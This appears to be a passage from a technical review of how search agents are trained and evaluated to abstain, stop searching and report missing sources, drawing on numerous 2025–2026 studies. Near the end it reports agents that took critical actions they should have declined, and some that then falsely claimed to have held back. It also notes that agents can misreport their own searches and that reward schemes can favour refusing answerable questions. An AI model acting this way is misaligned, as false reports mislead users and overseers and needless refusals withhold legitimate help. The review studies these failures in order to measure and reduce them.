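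*KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) divides training questions into four groups according to whether the model can answer without searching and whether the retrieved evidence is good enough. The model should abstain only when it cannot answer without searching and the evidence is inadequate. For each question, a second copy of the model receives a hint with the correct answer and the desired behaviour, and writes out its reasoning. The original model learns to reproduce that reasoning without the hint. Feng and colleagues argue that this works better than a single reward at the end, which can mark a response as wrong but doesn't teach the model to recognise missing evidence. They also subtract points when the model abstains on a question from the other three groups.

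On a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, the method had an average "unreliability rate" of 41.2% across nine benchmarks, compared with 58.0% for an earlier method that used only rewards. The unreliability rate is 100% minus both the score for right answers and the refusal rate. A model that refused every question would have a perfect rate of 0%, so some of the improvement could come from refusing questions the model could have answered.

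Two example runs show that learning when to abstain is different from learning when to stop searching. On an invalid question about a conductor, the trained model ran four searches, considered a candidate answer and then said it didn't know. When asked which organisation an Australian navy submarine belonged to, it ran ten searches before answering correctly, even though the question's wording contained the answer. The reward includes a small bonus for valid tool use, which may encourage these extra searches.

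*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) describes DAC, a method in which one model plays both a searcher and a generator that writes the answer. The generator earns a point for a right answer if the searcher's evidence is sufficient, or for abstaining if it is not. The searcher earns a point only when the evidence is sufficient and the generator doesn't abstain. These rules avoid penalising either role for the other's failure.

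Abstaining is the easier way for the generator to earn a point, so Park and colleagues expected it to abstain too often. To prevent this, they added irrelevant documents to evidence that was already sufficient, which taught the generator to find the answer among them instead of abstaining. DAC matched 42.3% of reference answers across seven benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for Search-R1 trained from the same model. This suggests that training a model to abstain need not make it worse at answering. But the evaluation didn't allow the generator to abstain, so it doesn't show how well DAC abstains when evidence is missing.

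DAC also tested sufficiency loosely, counting evidence as sufficient if any document contained the reference answer or if the generator's answer matched it. A lucky guess or a correct answer from memory could therefore earn the point.

The training in *EchoSpec* is closer to the case of a missing source. For some questions, Yang and colleagues delete the supporting evidence from the collection, and the model earns 1 point for abstaining. Any answer incurs a penalty, even one that would have been right before the deletion, so the model can't gain points by guessing or answering from memory. When the source is available, abstaining earns 0, and a right answer earns the full point only if the model retrieved the source. The preliminary examples of abstention all contain at least three of a possible four searches, so the model learns to abstain after a fairly full search.

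The next table compares these rewards.

| Method | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention | Searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match training | 1 | 0 | 0 | Free |
| MASH | 1, with a discount for extra searches | 0 | No separate reward | Lowers the reward for right answers only |
| AWA-RL | 1 | 0 | Depends on the question | Free |
| KbSD | Depends on overlap with the reference | Little or nothing | Rewarded on unanswerable questions, penalised on others | Small bonus for valid tool use |
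| DAC (generator) | 1 if the evidence is sufficient | 0 | 1 if the evidence is insufficient | Free |
| EchoSpec | 1, or less if the model didn't retrieve the source | A penalty | 1 if the source is missing | Free |

None of these methods penalizes searches in a run that ends in abstention. MASH belongs in the top-right cell of the two-by-two table, and the methods that reward abstention belong in the bottom-left cell. An agent trained by one of them might tell the user that it couldn't find the cork limit, but its reward would give it no reason to stop after five searches instead of eight.

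### When an agent misjudges its chances

A confidence threshold helps only if the agent can estimate its chance of being right. An agent that thinks its guess about cork is 80% likely to be right will answer at a threshold of 0.75. If such guesses are right only 20% of the time, it will lose an average of 2.2 points per guess.

Right-or-wrong training can make this problem worse. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that it often leaves models with less accurate confidence and more wrong answers on other kinds of task. The remedy it proposes is to have the model state its confidence *p* and to score that too:

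reward = correct − (*p* − correct)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a stated probability was from the outcome. For the guess that is right 20% of the time, the expected reward is +0.04 if the model states a confidence of 0.2 and −0.45 if it states 0.9. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the actual chance of being right. A separate program can then use that confidence to decide whether to show the answer or abstain.

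*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward of the same form from a threshold rule. It starts with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for abstaining, so answering is again worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above *t*. Averaging this reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 leads to the Brier score. Developers can therefore train a model once and let each user choose a threshold later.

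It is less clear whether stated confidence stays accurate after a long search, and the evidence is indirect. Xie and colleagues found that models abstained slightly less often when they reasoned for longer, which could mean that longer reasoning makes a model more confident without making it more accurate. Long searches also return more text, including near misses such as Part 2, that an agent may mistake for support. A model whose confidence is accurate after one search could be overconfident after eight, and training it only on short searches wouldn't correct that.

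### How large the penalty should be

Even with accurate confidence, developers have to choose a threshold, and the choice can change which system looks best. AWA-RL was best by the measure that Zhang and colleagues used, RA-F1, which combines accuracy with precision (the share of attempted answers that are right). It can be rewritten as

RA-F1 = right / (right + wrong + ½ · abstained)

An abstention therefore counts half as much against a model as a wrong answer. At AWA-RL's score of 0.585, a model can raise its score by answering instead of abstaining if the answer has more than about a 29% chance of being right, which is a low threshold for a safety standard.

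The table shows the published results rescored with two other penalties, in points per 100 questions. All the results are for models that had been given the preliminary examples.

| Reward for abstaining | Right (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | RA-F1 | Score with penalty of 1 | Score with penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 | 0.556 | 11.6 | −75.6 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 | 0.585 | 25.0 | −30.8 |
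| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 15.9 | 0.561 | 29.9 | −1.9 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9 | 33.8 | 19.3 | 0.561 | 27.6 | −11.0 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 13.3 | 0.540 | 29.3 | +2.7 |

With a penalty of 3, the fixed reward of 0.8 scores highest, although it has the lowest RA-F1 in the table. It is also the only one of the five to score above 0, which is what a model that never answers would score.

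Ravikumar found a similar reversal when he rescored published results for eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-4o was second in accuracy but sixth when each wrong answer lost one point, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. When each wrong answer lost two points, Claude 3 Sonnet rose to first place and o1-preview, the most accurate model, fell to fifth. A model that always abstained would have scored higher than all eight under both penalties.

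Penalties can favor a model that never answers, which seems a serious objection because such a model is useless. Ravikumar replies that any model beats constant abstention if its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds the threshold. None of these models reached that accuracy at thresholds of 50% or 67%, because even o1-preview was right on only 47% of the questions it attempted. He recommends publishing results for a range of penalties, along with abstention rates and a measure of calibration, so developers can choose the penalty that suits their use.

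Kalai and colleagues agree that the right penalty depends on the harm a wrong answer would do, but they consider it impractical to determine that harm for every question and user. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold as long as the instructions state it. They argue that without a stated threshold, no single model can be best for everyone unless it is always right. In the cork example, someone writing a quiz might accept a threshold of 0.5, while a manufacturer who must comply with the limit might want 0.9 or higher.

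It is also uncertain whether public benchmarks must change before agents improve. Ravikumar argues that they must, but concedes that several developers have already made their models abstain more reliably through honesty training. GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test with an unavailable search tool also suggests that a developer can make large gains on a related problem without new leaderboards. Ravikumar says he would no longer call benchmark reform a prerequisite if honesty training alone brought errors below 10% on a suitable test of abstention. His proposal covers only questions with short, separate answers, and he leaves open how to score tasks in which a model commits itself gradually over many steps, as a search agent does when it settles on Part 2 and keeps looking for support.

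## Designing search budgets and stopping rules

A developer who can't retrain a model can still limit its search costs with external controls. A silent limit cuts the agent off without warning. A visible counter shows the agent how many calls remain and lets the model decide when to stop. A controller estimates the value of the next call and chooses the next step for the model. A sufficiency check reads the retrieved text and ends the search once the text supports an answer. All four can save money when an answer exists, but most have no good way to end a search for a source that doesn't exist.

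### Silent limits

Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp with limits of 10, 30 and 100 calls per tool, without telling it the limits. Accuracy was 10.3%, 10.5% and 12.6%, respectively. The highest limit hardly constrained the agent, which averaged 14 searches and needed more than 50 on under 1% of questions. It usually stopped on its own because it had settled on an answer or was stuck. Gemini 2.5 Flash searched twice as much and reached the limit of 100 on 2.6% of questions.

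A limit also has to cover every layer of the system that can repeat a call. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that retry counts multiply when each layer retries on its own. If the network code tries a request three times, the agent loop repeats the step three times and the harness allows five rounds of waiting, one search can turn into 45 requests. The paper's own harness never retries a failed login or a malformed request, and it limits the total with a cap of five waiting rounds and an overall deadline. A harness should count timeouts separately from searches that ran and found nothing, because even 45 timeouts are not evidence of whether NSB 4417-3 exists.

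### Budget Tracker

Liu and colleagues address unused calls with Budget Tracker, which involves no extra model training. After each tool response, the harness adds a notice of calls used and remaining that ends, "Make the best use of the available resources." The agent also gets advice at the start on how to search with a large or small budget.

| Limit per tool | Counter | Correct (%) | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question (cents) |
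|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 |
| 30 | No | 10.5 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 |
| 100 | No | 12.6 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8 | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 |

With the counter and a limit of 10, the agent did as well as it had with a limit of 100 and no counter, and it cost 31.3% less. The saving came from the lower limit. At the same limit of 10, the counter led the agent to use more of its calls, which nearly doubled the number of pages opened and raised the cost by 31%. The counter also raised accuracy by 2.5 points, or about 30 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, so the extra spending was worthwhile.

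The counter's effect on the number of calls depends on the task. In a test of customer-service conversations with a limit of 10 calls, the counter cut the average from 6.3 to 5.4 while the success rate rose from 47.8% to 55.5%.

None of this shows what a counter does when no answer exists. Liu and colleagues' objective counts only correct answers, and every BrowseComp question has an answer. The closest evidence comes from the test with a broken search tool, in which smaller models that could see a counter mostly waited until their last action to answer. On the cork question, a counter could well lead an agent to use all eight searches.

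In another of their experiments, whenever the agent proposed an answer, the harness told it that it had budget left and should explore more sources. This improved accuracy at first, but the gains then levelled off. When the source doesn't exist, the same message tells the agent to search more than it should.

### BATS and the decision to change direction

BATS builds a fuller system around the counter. It first sorts the clues in a question into those that could produce candidates and those that could only check one. It then keeps a plan in the form of a tree, with failed steps left in place so that the agent doesn't repeat them. When the agent proposes an answer, a verification step marks each condition in the question as satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable, and chooses one of three outcomes:

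- *Success*, if the answer satisfies every condition.
- *Continue*, if some conditions remain unverifiable but the direction looks promising and the budget allows more work.
- *Pivot*, if the evidence contradicts the answer or the budget can't support going deeper. The agent then starts in a new direction with a summary of what failed.

The run ends when any tool's budget is used up, and a language model picks the best of the verified answers.

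With 100 calls per tool, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%. A version that stopped at the first verified answer scored 18.7%, so about half of the gain depends on using more of the budget after that point. Removing the verification step from the early-stopping version lowered accuracy to 15.4%, but the agent uses that step both to check answers and to decide when to change direction, so the result doesn't isolate the value of changing direction.

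On the cork question, verification could rule out a wrong figure, which a counter can't do. If the agent proposed 0.10 milligrams, the check should show that Part 2 covers laminate, which contradicts the question, and the figure should be rejected. But the agent would then pivot, and pivot again after the next failure, because none of the three outcomes is to report that the source could not be found.

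### How many searches to allow

McCleary and Ghawaly (2026) varied the search limit for six models from 2024 and 2025 in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*. Each agent saw its remaining searches and tokens at every step. Once an agent had used all its searches, the harness removed the search tool and the agent had to answer with the information it had. The table gives the average accuracy of the six models.

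| Searches allowed | HotpotQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 59 |
| 2 | 71 | 68 |
| 3 | 75 | 72 |
| No limit | 75 | 77 |

McCleary and Ghawaly conclude that accuracy rises up to about three searches and then levels off. That fits the average result on HotpotQA, though three of the six models lost accuracy without a limit and three gained. It fits TriviaQA less well. DeepSeek V3 scored 71% there with three searches and 86% without a limit, so a developer who limited it to three would have lost 15 percentage points of accuracy.

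Better retrieval helped more than further searches did. On HotpotQA, combining word matching with dense retrieval and then reranking the results raised average accuracy by 9.3 points. Better retrieval raises *d* in the earlier formula, the chance that one search finds an existing document. Each failed search is then stronger evidence that the document isn't there, an effect that a higher search limit doesn't have.

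### A controller that values the next call

Under the stopping rule described earlier, an agent should search again only if the expected gain outweighs the resources the search would use. The controller in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) approximates this comparison at every step. It works on top of the tree search from *Spend Less, Reason Better* and needs no training.

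The controller chooses among three actions: search, decompose (search for a missing intermediate fact) and answer. It starts by estimating the usefulness of each:

utility = progress + structure − budget penalty

"Progress" is a language model's estimate of how much the action would add. "Structure" adjusts for signs such as an unresolved intermediate fact, a repeated loop or weak support for an answer. The penalty makes searching less attractive as the budget runs down. The controller then divides by a cost scale *d* for that action, which is unrelated to the *d* in the formula for belief:

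score = max(0, utility) / (*d* + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Fixed rules then adjust the scores, for example by blocking an early answer to a question that needs several facts. The controller takes the action with the highest adjusted score.

Suppose the agent has three calls for the cork question, and its first search returns Part 2. The numbers below are invented and leave out decomposition and the final adjustments.

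| Calls left | Action | Progress | Structure | Penalty | Utility | Cost scale | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Search | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Answer | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | Search | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | Answer | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With two calls left, the controller searches. After that search also fails, it answers because its budget is smaller and another search looks less promising. It is right to stop early, but the likely answer is 0.10 milligrams, and the evidence for an answer is no better than it was before the search.

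If every utility is negative, all three scores are zero, and the controller still has to choose an action even though none is worth taking. When the budget runs out, a "budget backstop" instructs the model to answer from the evidence it has and, if that evidence is partial, to prefer the best-supported short answer. Fang and colleagues use the word "abstain" for a later step, where it means leaving the agent's answer unedited. A natural addition would be a fourth action, answering "I could not find it", scored by how useful that honest answer is to the user.

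The controller usually helped when answers existed. Fang and colleagues tested budgets from one tool call and 100 output tokens to three calls and 500 tokens, on four sets of questions that need several facts. They scored answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer. With Qwen3-32B, the controller beat BATS in 10 of 16 combinations of question set and budget, and the plain tree search in 15. It did best with the smaller budgets. It also cut the average time per question from 20.9 to 15.2 seconds.

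The results were less favourable elsewhere. BATS often did better with larger budgets, and with the larger Qwen3.5-122B the results were mixed. A bigger budget sometimes lowered accuracy. The controller also seems fragile, since removing any one of its four main parts lowered average F1 from 0.52 to between 0.38 and 0.41, roughly what the tree search scored with no controller. Its fixed weights may therefore suit only the full combination. The experiments allowed at most three calls, so they don't cover the long, fruitless searches that a developer would most want to cut short.

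### Checking whether the evidence is enough

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) leaves the agent unchanged and adds a separate verifier. The system first lists the claims that an answer would need, one for each reasoning step. After every search, the verifier compares the new sentences with each claim and labels them a match, a partial match or no match. The search stops when every claim has a match.

A small agent with three billion parameters reached its search limit on 78% to 88% of questions, so there was a lot of searching to cut. When HALT used claims taken from the question sets' own annotations, it cut the agent's searching by 20% to 45% and changed accuracy by about one percentage point. It cut less when the claims were generated from the question alone, which is all a real system would have.

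By contrast, the seven-billion-parameter agent almost always stopped on its own, and on 51% to 79% of questions it did so before the evidence covered every claim. When Roh and Han forced it to continue on the 511 HotpotQA questions where it had stopped too soon, the share of correct answers rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Only 57% of these runs reached full coverage, even though the collection contained the supporting text every time. An unfinished checklist is therefore weak evidence that a source is missing, since the agent may be searching badly or the verifier may have missed a match.

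On the cork question, the checklist would include a claim about the limit in NSB 4417-3. No document can support that claim, so HALT would never stop the search. Roh and Han describe HALT as "abstaining" in such cases, meaning that the verifier doesn't intervene and the agent keeps searching until it reaches its own limit. Chandradevan and colleagues make the same distinction when they call such checks complementary to their refusing search tool, which gives a signal when evidence is absent.

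A single confidence signal may not be enough to decide both when an agent should search again (low confidence) and when it should abstain (very low confidence). *Reject or Refine?* (2026), a paper under review, tested this on 41,145 cases. Measures based on the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words were barely better than chance at separating questions that retrieval could rescue from those it couldn't (an AUC of 0.52 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance). With these measures, the system never rejected a question that it should have rejected.

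*Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (Dong, Lin and Ding, 2026) describes a system that can abstain when its searches fail. The system labels every retrieved document as supportive, contextual or irrelevant, and keeps the irrelevant ones as a record of unproductive search directions. After each round, a language model checks whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, the model lists the gaps and conflicts and writes a new query that avoids those directions. At the last permitted round, the system abstains if key parts of the question still lack support, recent results are mostly unhelpful, and the same directions keep proving useless.

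This design fits the cork question better than any of those above, because all three conditions would hold and the agent could say so. It wouldn't save any searches, though, since the system considers abstaining only at its limit. The evaluation also didn't test the failure step. Dong and colleagues used questions with known answers and scored replies by how well they matched them, so a correct decision to abstain could earn no credit.

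### Noticing that a search has stalled

A harness can measure signs of a stalled search without knowing the answer. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) followed seven research agents in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* and found that most made nearly all their progress in the first few steps. After that, they retrieved fewer new documents and kept returning to ones they had already seen.

The paper proposes four signals, which a controller uses to let the agent continue, to redirect it, or to stop the search and have it answer:

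- Coverage is the average over the question's conditions, counting 1 for a condition the evidence fully covers, 0.5 for a partly covered one and 0 for the rest.
- Novelty is the share of documents in the latest results that the agent hasn't seen before.
- Diversity is how far the latest query differs in meaning from the previous one.
- Similarity to the original question is a safeguard against wandering off the topic.

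The controller saved an average of 14 searches per question and raised accuracy by 3% on BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs BrowseComp questions with a fixed document collection. It saved four to six searches on the other two sets. One of those sets belongs to Thomson Reuters, where some of the researchers work.

Measuring both coverage and novelty can help an agent recognize that a source may be missing. In the cork example, suppose the question has three conditions (the right standard, cork flooring and a formaldehyde limit) and Part 2 partly covers the last. Coverage is then 0.5/3, or about 0.17. The first search returns five new passages, so novelty is 1. The reworded search returns the same five, so novelty falls to 0 and coverage stays at 0.17. HALT would register only that coverage is incomplete, while the two signals together indicate that this way of searching is exhausted.

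Repeated searches don't indicate that other approaches would also fail, so the right response is to redirect the agent first and stop it only later. Liu and Zhu offer some support for treating repetition as a warning. Among agents given the same question, those that repeated themselves more were less likely to find a document containing the answer. However, the difference was only about two percentage points for a typical increase in repetition, and it could reflect differences between the models.

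The controller would still need a different ending for the cork question, because the agent writes an answer whenever its search is stopped. Two of the seven agents, GLM-4.7 and Tongyi, kept improving gradually throughout their runs, so a threshold set on the other five could stop them too soon.

### Retrying, switching and capping a line of inquiry

After a failed call, an agent can repeat it, correct it, try another source or give up, and small details of the harness affect which it chooses. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with the same error text in different places in the conversation. Removing the failed exchange caused severe stopping failures in Llama models. Keeping it and putting the feedback in a new user message avoided these failures, though this arrangement wasn't the best for every model. A harness that deletes old results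 to save space may therefore also delete the evidence of failure that would lead the agent to stop.

The harness can make the agent switch sources by disabling the one it is using. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents a backup search tool, no agent became noticeably more likely to leave the broken tool as useless results accumulated. The researchers then disabled the broken tool after five results that the agent judged useless. With this rule, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were 26 and 30 percentage points more likely to leave after an unbroken series of useless results than after a mixed one. The rule guarantees such a difference, so the figures confirm that it worked as designed but don't show that the answers improved.

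Closing a source while the run continues is one way to cap a line of inquiry, which could be a source, a guess about the answer or a way of describing the document. The argument for such caps is that reworded queries tend to fail together. In the earlier example, the document has an even chance of being easy to find (*d* = 0.9) or hard to find (*d* = 0.1), and the initial belief that it exists is 0.7. The table extends this example by letting the document be easy or hard to find independently on each line, and shows the belief that it exists after eight failures.

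| How the agent divides eight searches | Belief that the document exists |
|---|---|
| Eight on one line | 0.33 |
| Four on each of two lines | 0.20 |
| Two on each of four lines | 0.06 |
| One on each of eight lines | 0.01 |

The same number of searches gives a much clearer answer when the agent spreads them across several lines of inquiry. Real lines of inquiry are rarely independent, and if they all use one index that lacks the document, dividing the searches among them doesn't help. Still, the calculation supports a cap of two or three calls per line over a single cap of eight calls.

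BATS and the stagnation controller both move agents away from poor directions, but neither sets a fixed cap on each line of search, and their tests used questions that had answers. The evidence for using such caps when a source doesn't exist is therefore mostly the arithmetic above.

### Quitting just before a slow source succeeds

A cap per line works badly when the agent must take several steps before a source can produce anything. Suppose the Northern Standards Board lists its standards in numerical order over four catalogue pages, which the agent must open in turn, and Part 3 would be on the last. Opening each page carries a penalty of 0.05, finding the listing earns a reward of 1, and there is a 50% chance that Part 3 is listed.

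Opening all four pages has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.20 = +0.30. But an agent that looks only one step ahead stops at once, because opening the first page subtracts 0.05 and has no chance of showing Part 3. A cap of three calls does worse. The agent loses 0.15 and stops before the fourth page, the only one that might show Part 3. Opening that page would have subtracted another 0.05 but added an expected 0.5.

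The one-step rule is safe when the prospects of a search only decline. Here they improve with every page, so the harness should evaluate the four pages together. It could also take novelty into account, since each catalogue page is new to the agent even though none of the first three covers another condition. A rule that counts only useless results doesn't measure this novelty.

The same problem arises when a tool can recover from a fault, although there are no pages to count. The rule that made agents answer after five useless results did badly when the tool recovered after exactly five. Past runs can mislead a developer choosing a better limit, because runs that all stopped at five can't show whether a sixth attempt would have succeeded. Letting a small random share of runs continue past the limit would show how often continuing leads to success.

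The fourth page is also useful if Part 3 isn't on it, because a gap in the catalogue is strong evidence that Part 3 doesn't exist. A controller that scores pages only by progress towards an answer would score that page too low.

### A budget for the cork question

With eight calls and access to the catalogue, an agent could divide its budget like this:

| Line of inquiry | Calls | If nothing turns up |
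|---|---|---|
| The number "NSB 4417-3" | 2 | Stop rewording it |
| Cork flooring and formaldehyde, without the number | 1 | The limit probably isn't in this index under another number |
| The board's catalogue | 4 | The board probably never issued Part 3 |
| Other documents that cite the number | 1 | Ask the user where it came from |

The agent also needs a final turn that searching can't use up. If the limit is in money, the harness should allow another search only while

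money left ≥ highest likely cost of the search + cost of the final report

Suppose the budget is 20 cents, a search costs up to 2 cents and the report costs 3. After eight searches, 4 cents remain, and another search could leave too little for the report, so the agent stops searching and writes it. If the agent didn't reserve money for the report, it could make ten searches and end with an empty answer, as Avilla's agent did when its money ran out. The cost estimates need some slack because, as Fang and colleagues note, an agent can't know exactly how many tokens a step will use until it has taken it.

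Forced final turns are common, but experiments rarely test their effect. McCleary and Ghawaly varied the number of searches, the retrieval method and the number of tokens, but always required an answer at the limit. Nemotron returned many empty replies after 20 rounds, so reserving a final turn doesn't guarantee a usable answer. A test on missing sources would compare the same agent with no final turn, with a final turn in which it must answer, and with one in which it is explicitly allowed to reply "not found".

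The final report should list what the agent searched. *When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faults (not the similarly named study by Kaynar and colleagues), uses a prompt that comes close to requiring this. It tells the agent never to replace a tool result with its own knowledge and, if a required step proves impossible, to stop and report which step failed and why. The resulting report gives the user a reason for the failure, but not the queries or the places searched. The status line that reduced fabrication in Gemini 2.5 Flash is another partial test of the idea.

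An agent can also misreport its own search, so it is safer for the harness to compile the list from its log, which it must keep, and for the model to write only the explanation. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, the harness discards all but the latest tool response to save space, so an agent writing its last message about cork might see only the final page.

For the cork question, the agent could then reply with something like: "I searched for NSB 4417-3 by number and by subject and found only Parts 1 and 2. The board's catalogue lists no Part 3. The 0.10 milligram limit in Part 2 is for laminate, not cork. Where did you find the number?"

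## Testing whether an agent knows when to stop

A reply like that one looks like good judgement, but an agent that abstained after eight searches on every question could write much the same thing. To tell which kind of agent wrote it, a tester has to run the same agent on questions whose source exists and also vary its budget.

### Four agents that one test can confuse

Suppose the index either holds Part 3, which a competent agent finds on its fourth search, or lacks it. These four agents are invented.

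| Agent | Source present, 8 searches allowed | Source missing, 8 allowed | Source missing, 16 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | Wrong answer after 1 | Wrong answer after 1 | Wrong answer after 1 |
| Early quitter | Abstains after 2 | Abstains after 2 | Abstains after 2 |
| Deadline waiter | Right answer after 4 | Abstains after 8 | Abstains after 16 |
| Evidence-based stopper | Right answer after 4 | Abstains after 5 | Abstains after 5 |

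When the source is missing and eight searches are allowed, three of the four agents abstain, so a test with only that condition would pass all three. Running the test with the source available identifies the agent that gives up too early, and allowing more searches identifies the one that abstains only when its budget runs out.

An agent that always gives up after five failures would still match the last row. The tester can detect this by varying how informative the failures are. If the second search returns the board's complete catalogue and Part 3 isn't in it, an agent that responds to evidence should stop there, while one that only counts failures will keep searching until its fifth failure. The same-step comparison from the experiment with the broken search tool also distinguishes the two agents.

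### Pairing each question with a version that lacks the evidence

Unanswerable questions have been common in reading tests for language models since SQuAD 2.0 in 2018, according to *RefusalBench* (2025). The over-searching study matched its unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar style. Paired tests control for more, because they keep the wording of the question the same and change only the evidence. When Chandradevan and colleagues deleted passages to make their pairs, their tool still returned its full number of results, so the length of the list didn't reveal the deletion.

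Deleting a document imitates an index hole, where the source exists but the index lacks it, so the right reply is "not found here". Testing claims that a source doesn't exist requires a third version of the index. For the cork question, the first version would contain Part 3, the second would omit it but include a catalogue that lists it, and the third would omit it and include a complete catalogue that doesn't list it. An agent that replies "there is no such standard" to both the second and third versions is ignoring the catalogue.

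### Checking that no other document gives the answer

The answer often appears in more than one document. *BrowseComp-Plus*, the fixed collection that Liu and Zhu used to trace what each search contributed, has an average of 6.1 documents with supporting evidence per question, of which 2.9 contain the answer. If a tester deleted only the documents that contain the answer, the others might still have enough clues for an agent to work it out.

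Searching the remaining text for the answer isn't always enough either. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how many publications an author has, where the answer is 7. The author's web page lists the publications but doesn't contain the figure "7", so a program searching for that figure would miss the page. Someone has to read the remaining documents that are most likely to give away the answer.

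### Why absence is hard to certify on the open web

On the open web, nobody can read all the remaining documents. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *LoHoSearch* when they tried to show that each of their 544 questions had only one answer. They built the questions from a map of links between about 7.6 million Wikipedia pages, and a program confirmed that only one answer fitted each pattern of links. But professional annotators who checked the finished questions could confirm a single answer for only 70.8%. For the other 29.2%, they searched thoroughly and found no alternative, but still couldn't rule one out. Similarly, an agent that has searched for Part 3 eight times without finding it can't rule out that it exists.

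A missing document can also appear online after the tester has checked for it, and publishing a test question about NSB 4417-3 can create a page that mentions the standard.

A closed collection solves these problems because the tester controls every document and can repeat a run exactly. But "does not exist" can then only mean "is not in this collection", unless the tester builds a catalogue that defines what exists. The agent also doesn't encounter changing pages or a commercial search engine's ranking.

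A closed collection may also be too small to be realistic. *BrowseComp-Plus* has 100,195 documents. Chen and colleagues enlarged it to 9.8 million, nearly a hundred times as many (the paper gives the factor as ten), and report that this didn't change their conclusions. But they tested only two agents, and neither answered more than 11% of the questions correctly in that comparison. They also note that some of the added documents may contain useful evidence that nobody has labelled. *CORE* (2026) uses the same questions with a collection of 553 million documents. Deleting the labelled evidence from a collection that large would probably make a question unanswerable, but unlabelled evidence might remain.

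### Measuring what the agent already knows

A tester can find out which answers could come from memory by running the same questions without a search tool. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of whether agents search or only confirm what they remember, did this with BrowseComp. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts.

The researchers then gave six models a search tool but removed all supporting documents from *BrowseComp-Plus*. The average success rate was 26.1% without search and 6.2% with it. They consider this a failure because the useless results led agents away from correct answers they already had. But the success rate counts only right answers, so it doesn't show how many of the lost answers became abstentions, which a user who wants a source might prefer.

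Models are less able to answer questions about recent facts from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions, each of which depends on something published in the 90 days before the set was built. Without search, every model tested scored below 2%. Newer models will learn these facts, so the questions need to be replaced regularly.

### Varying the budget and recording belief

The tester should run each pair with at least two budgets and record when the agent stops. If doubling the budget doubles the number of searches on the version with the missing source, the budget probably determines when the agent stops.

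It also helps to track the agent's confidence as it searches. *DualStake* (2026) asks a search agent for its confidence after every retrieval and again after its answer, and reports that adding these questions left performance about the same. In a paired test, confidence should rise when the agent finds the source and fall as searches fail. The tester should ask separately how likely the answer is to be right and how likely the source is to exist, because an agent can be sure that a standard exists without knowing what limit it sets.

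### AgentAbstain

*AgentAbstain* uses 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments to test agents that carry out tasks such as booking travel or managing files. The two tasks in a pair differ in a single element of the request, the environment or the tools, and that difference makes it wrong for the agent to go ahead with the second task.

The main measure, paired accuracy, counts a pair only if the agent completes the first task and declines the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%. The table gives the average for 17 models in each of the eight scenarios, calculated from the published results.

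| Scenario | When the agent can notice the problem | Paired accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | Before using tools | 51 |
| Ambiguous action | Before using tools | 39 |
| Conflicting constraints | Before using tools | 33 |
| High stakes | Before using tools | 36 |
| Insufficient tools | Before using tools | 67 |
| Tool failure | During the run | 56 |
| Conflicting evidence | During the run | 28 |
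| Emergent risk | During the run | 55 |

The models did best when they lacked the right tools and worst when the evidence conflicted. This suggests they may do poorly on the cork question, where the tool works but the brochure disagrees with the catalogue.

No model reached 60% overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, but Gemini completed more of the tasks it should have completed (90.5%, compared with 76.5% for Opus) and declined fewer of those it should have declined (65.4%, compared with 79.0%).

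The benchmark separates four outcomes for runs in which the agent should have declined. In 59.9% of these runs, the agent took no critical action and explicitly refused or asked for clarification. In 17.8%, it took no critical action but never clearly declined, which is the closest equivalent to an empty answer. In 19.7%, it simply went ahead. In the remaining 2.6%, it went ahead and then claimed to have held back. For example, some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

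In the scenarios where the problem appeared during the run, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen the warning sign in a tool result. The agents that kept searching after judging their results useless behaved similarly.

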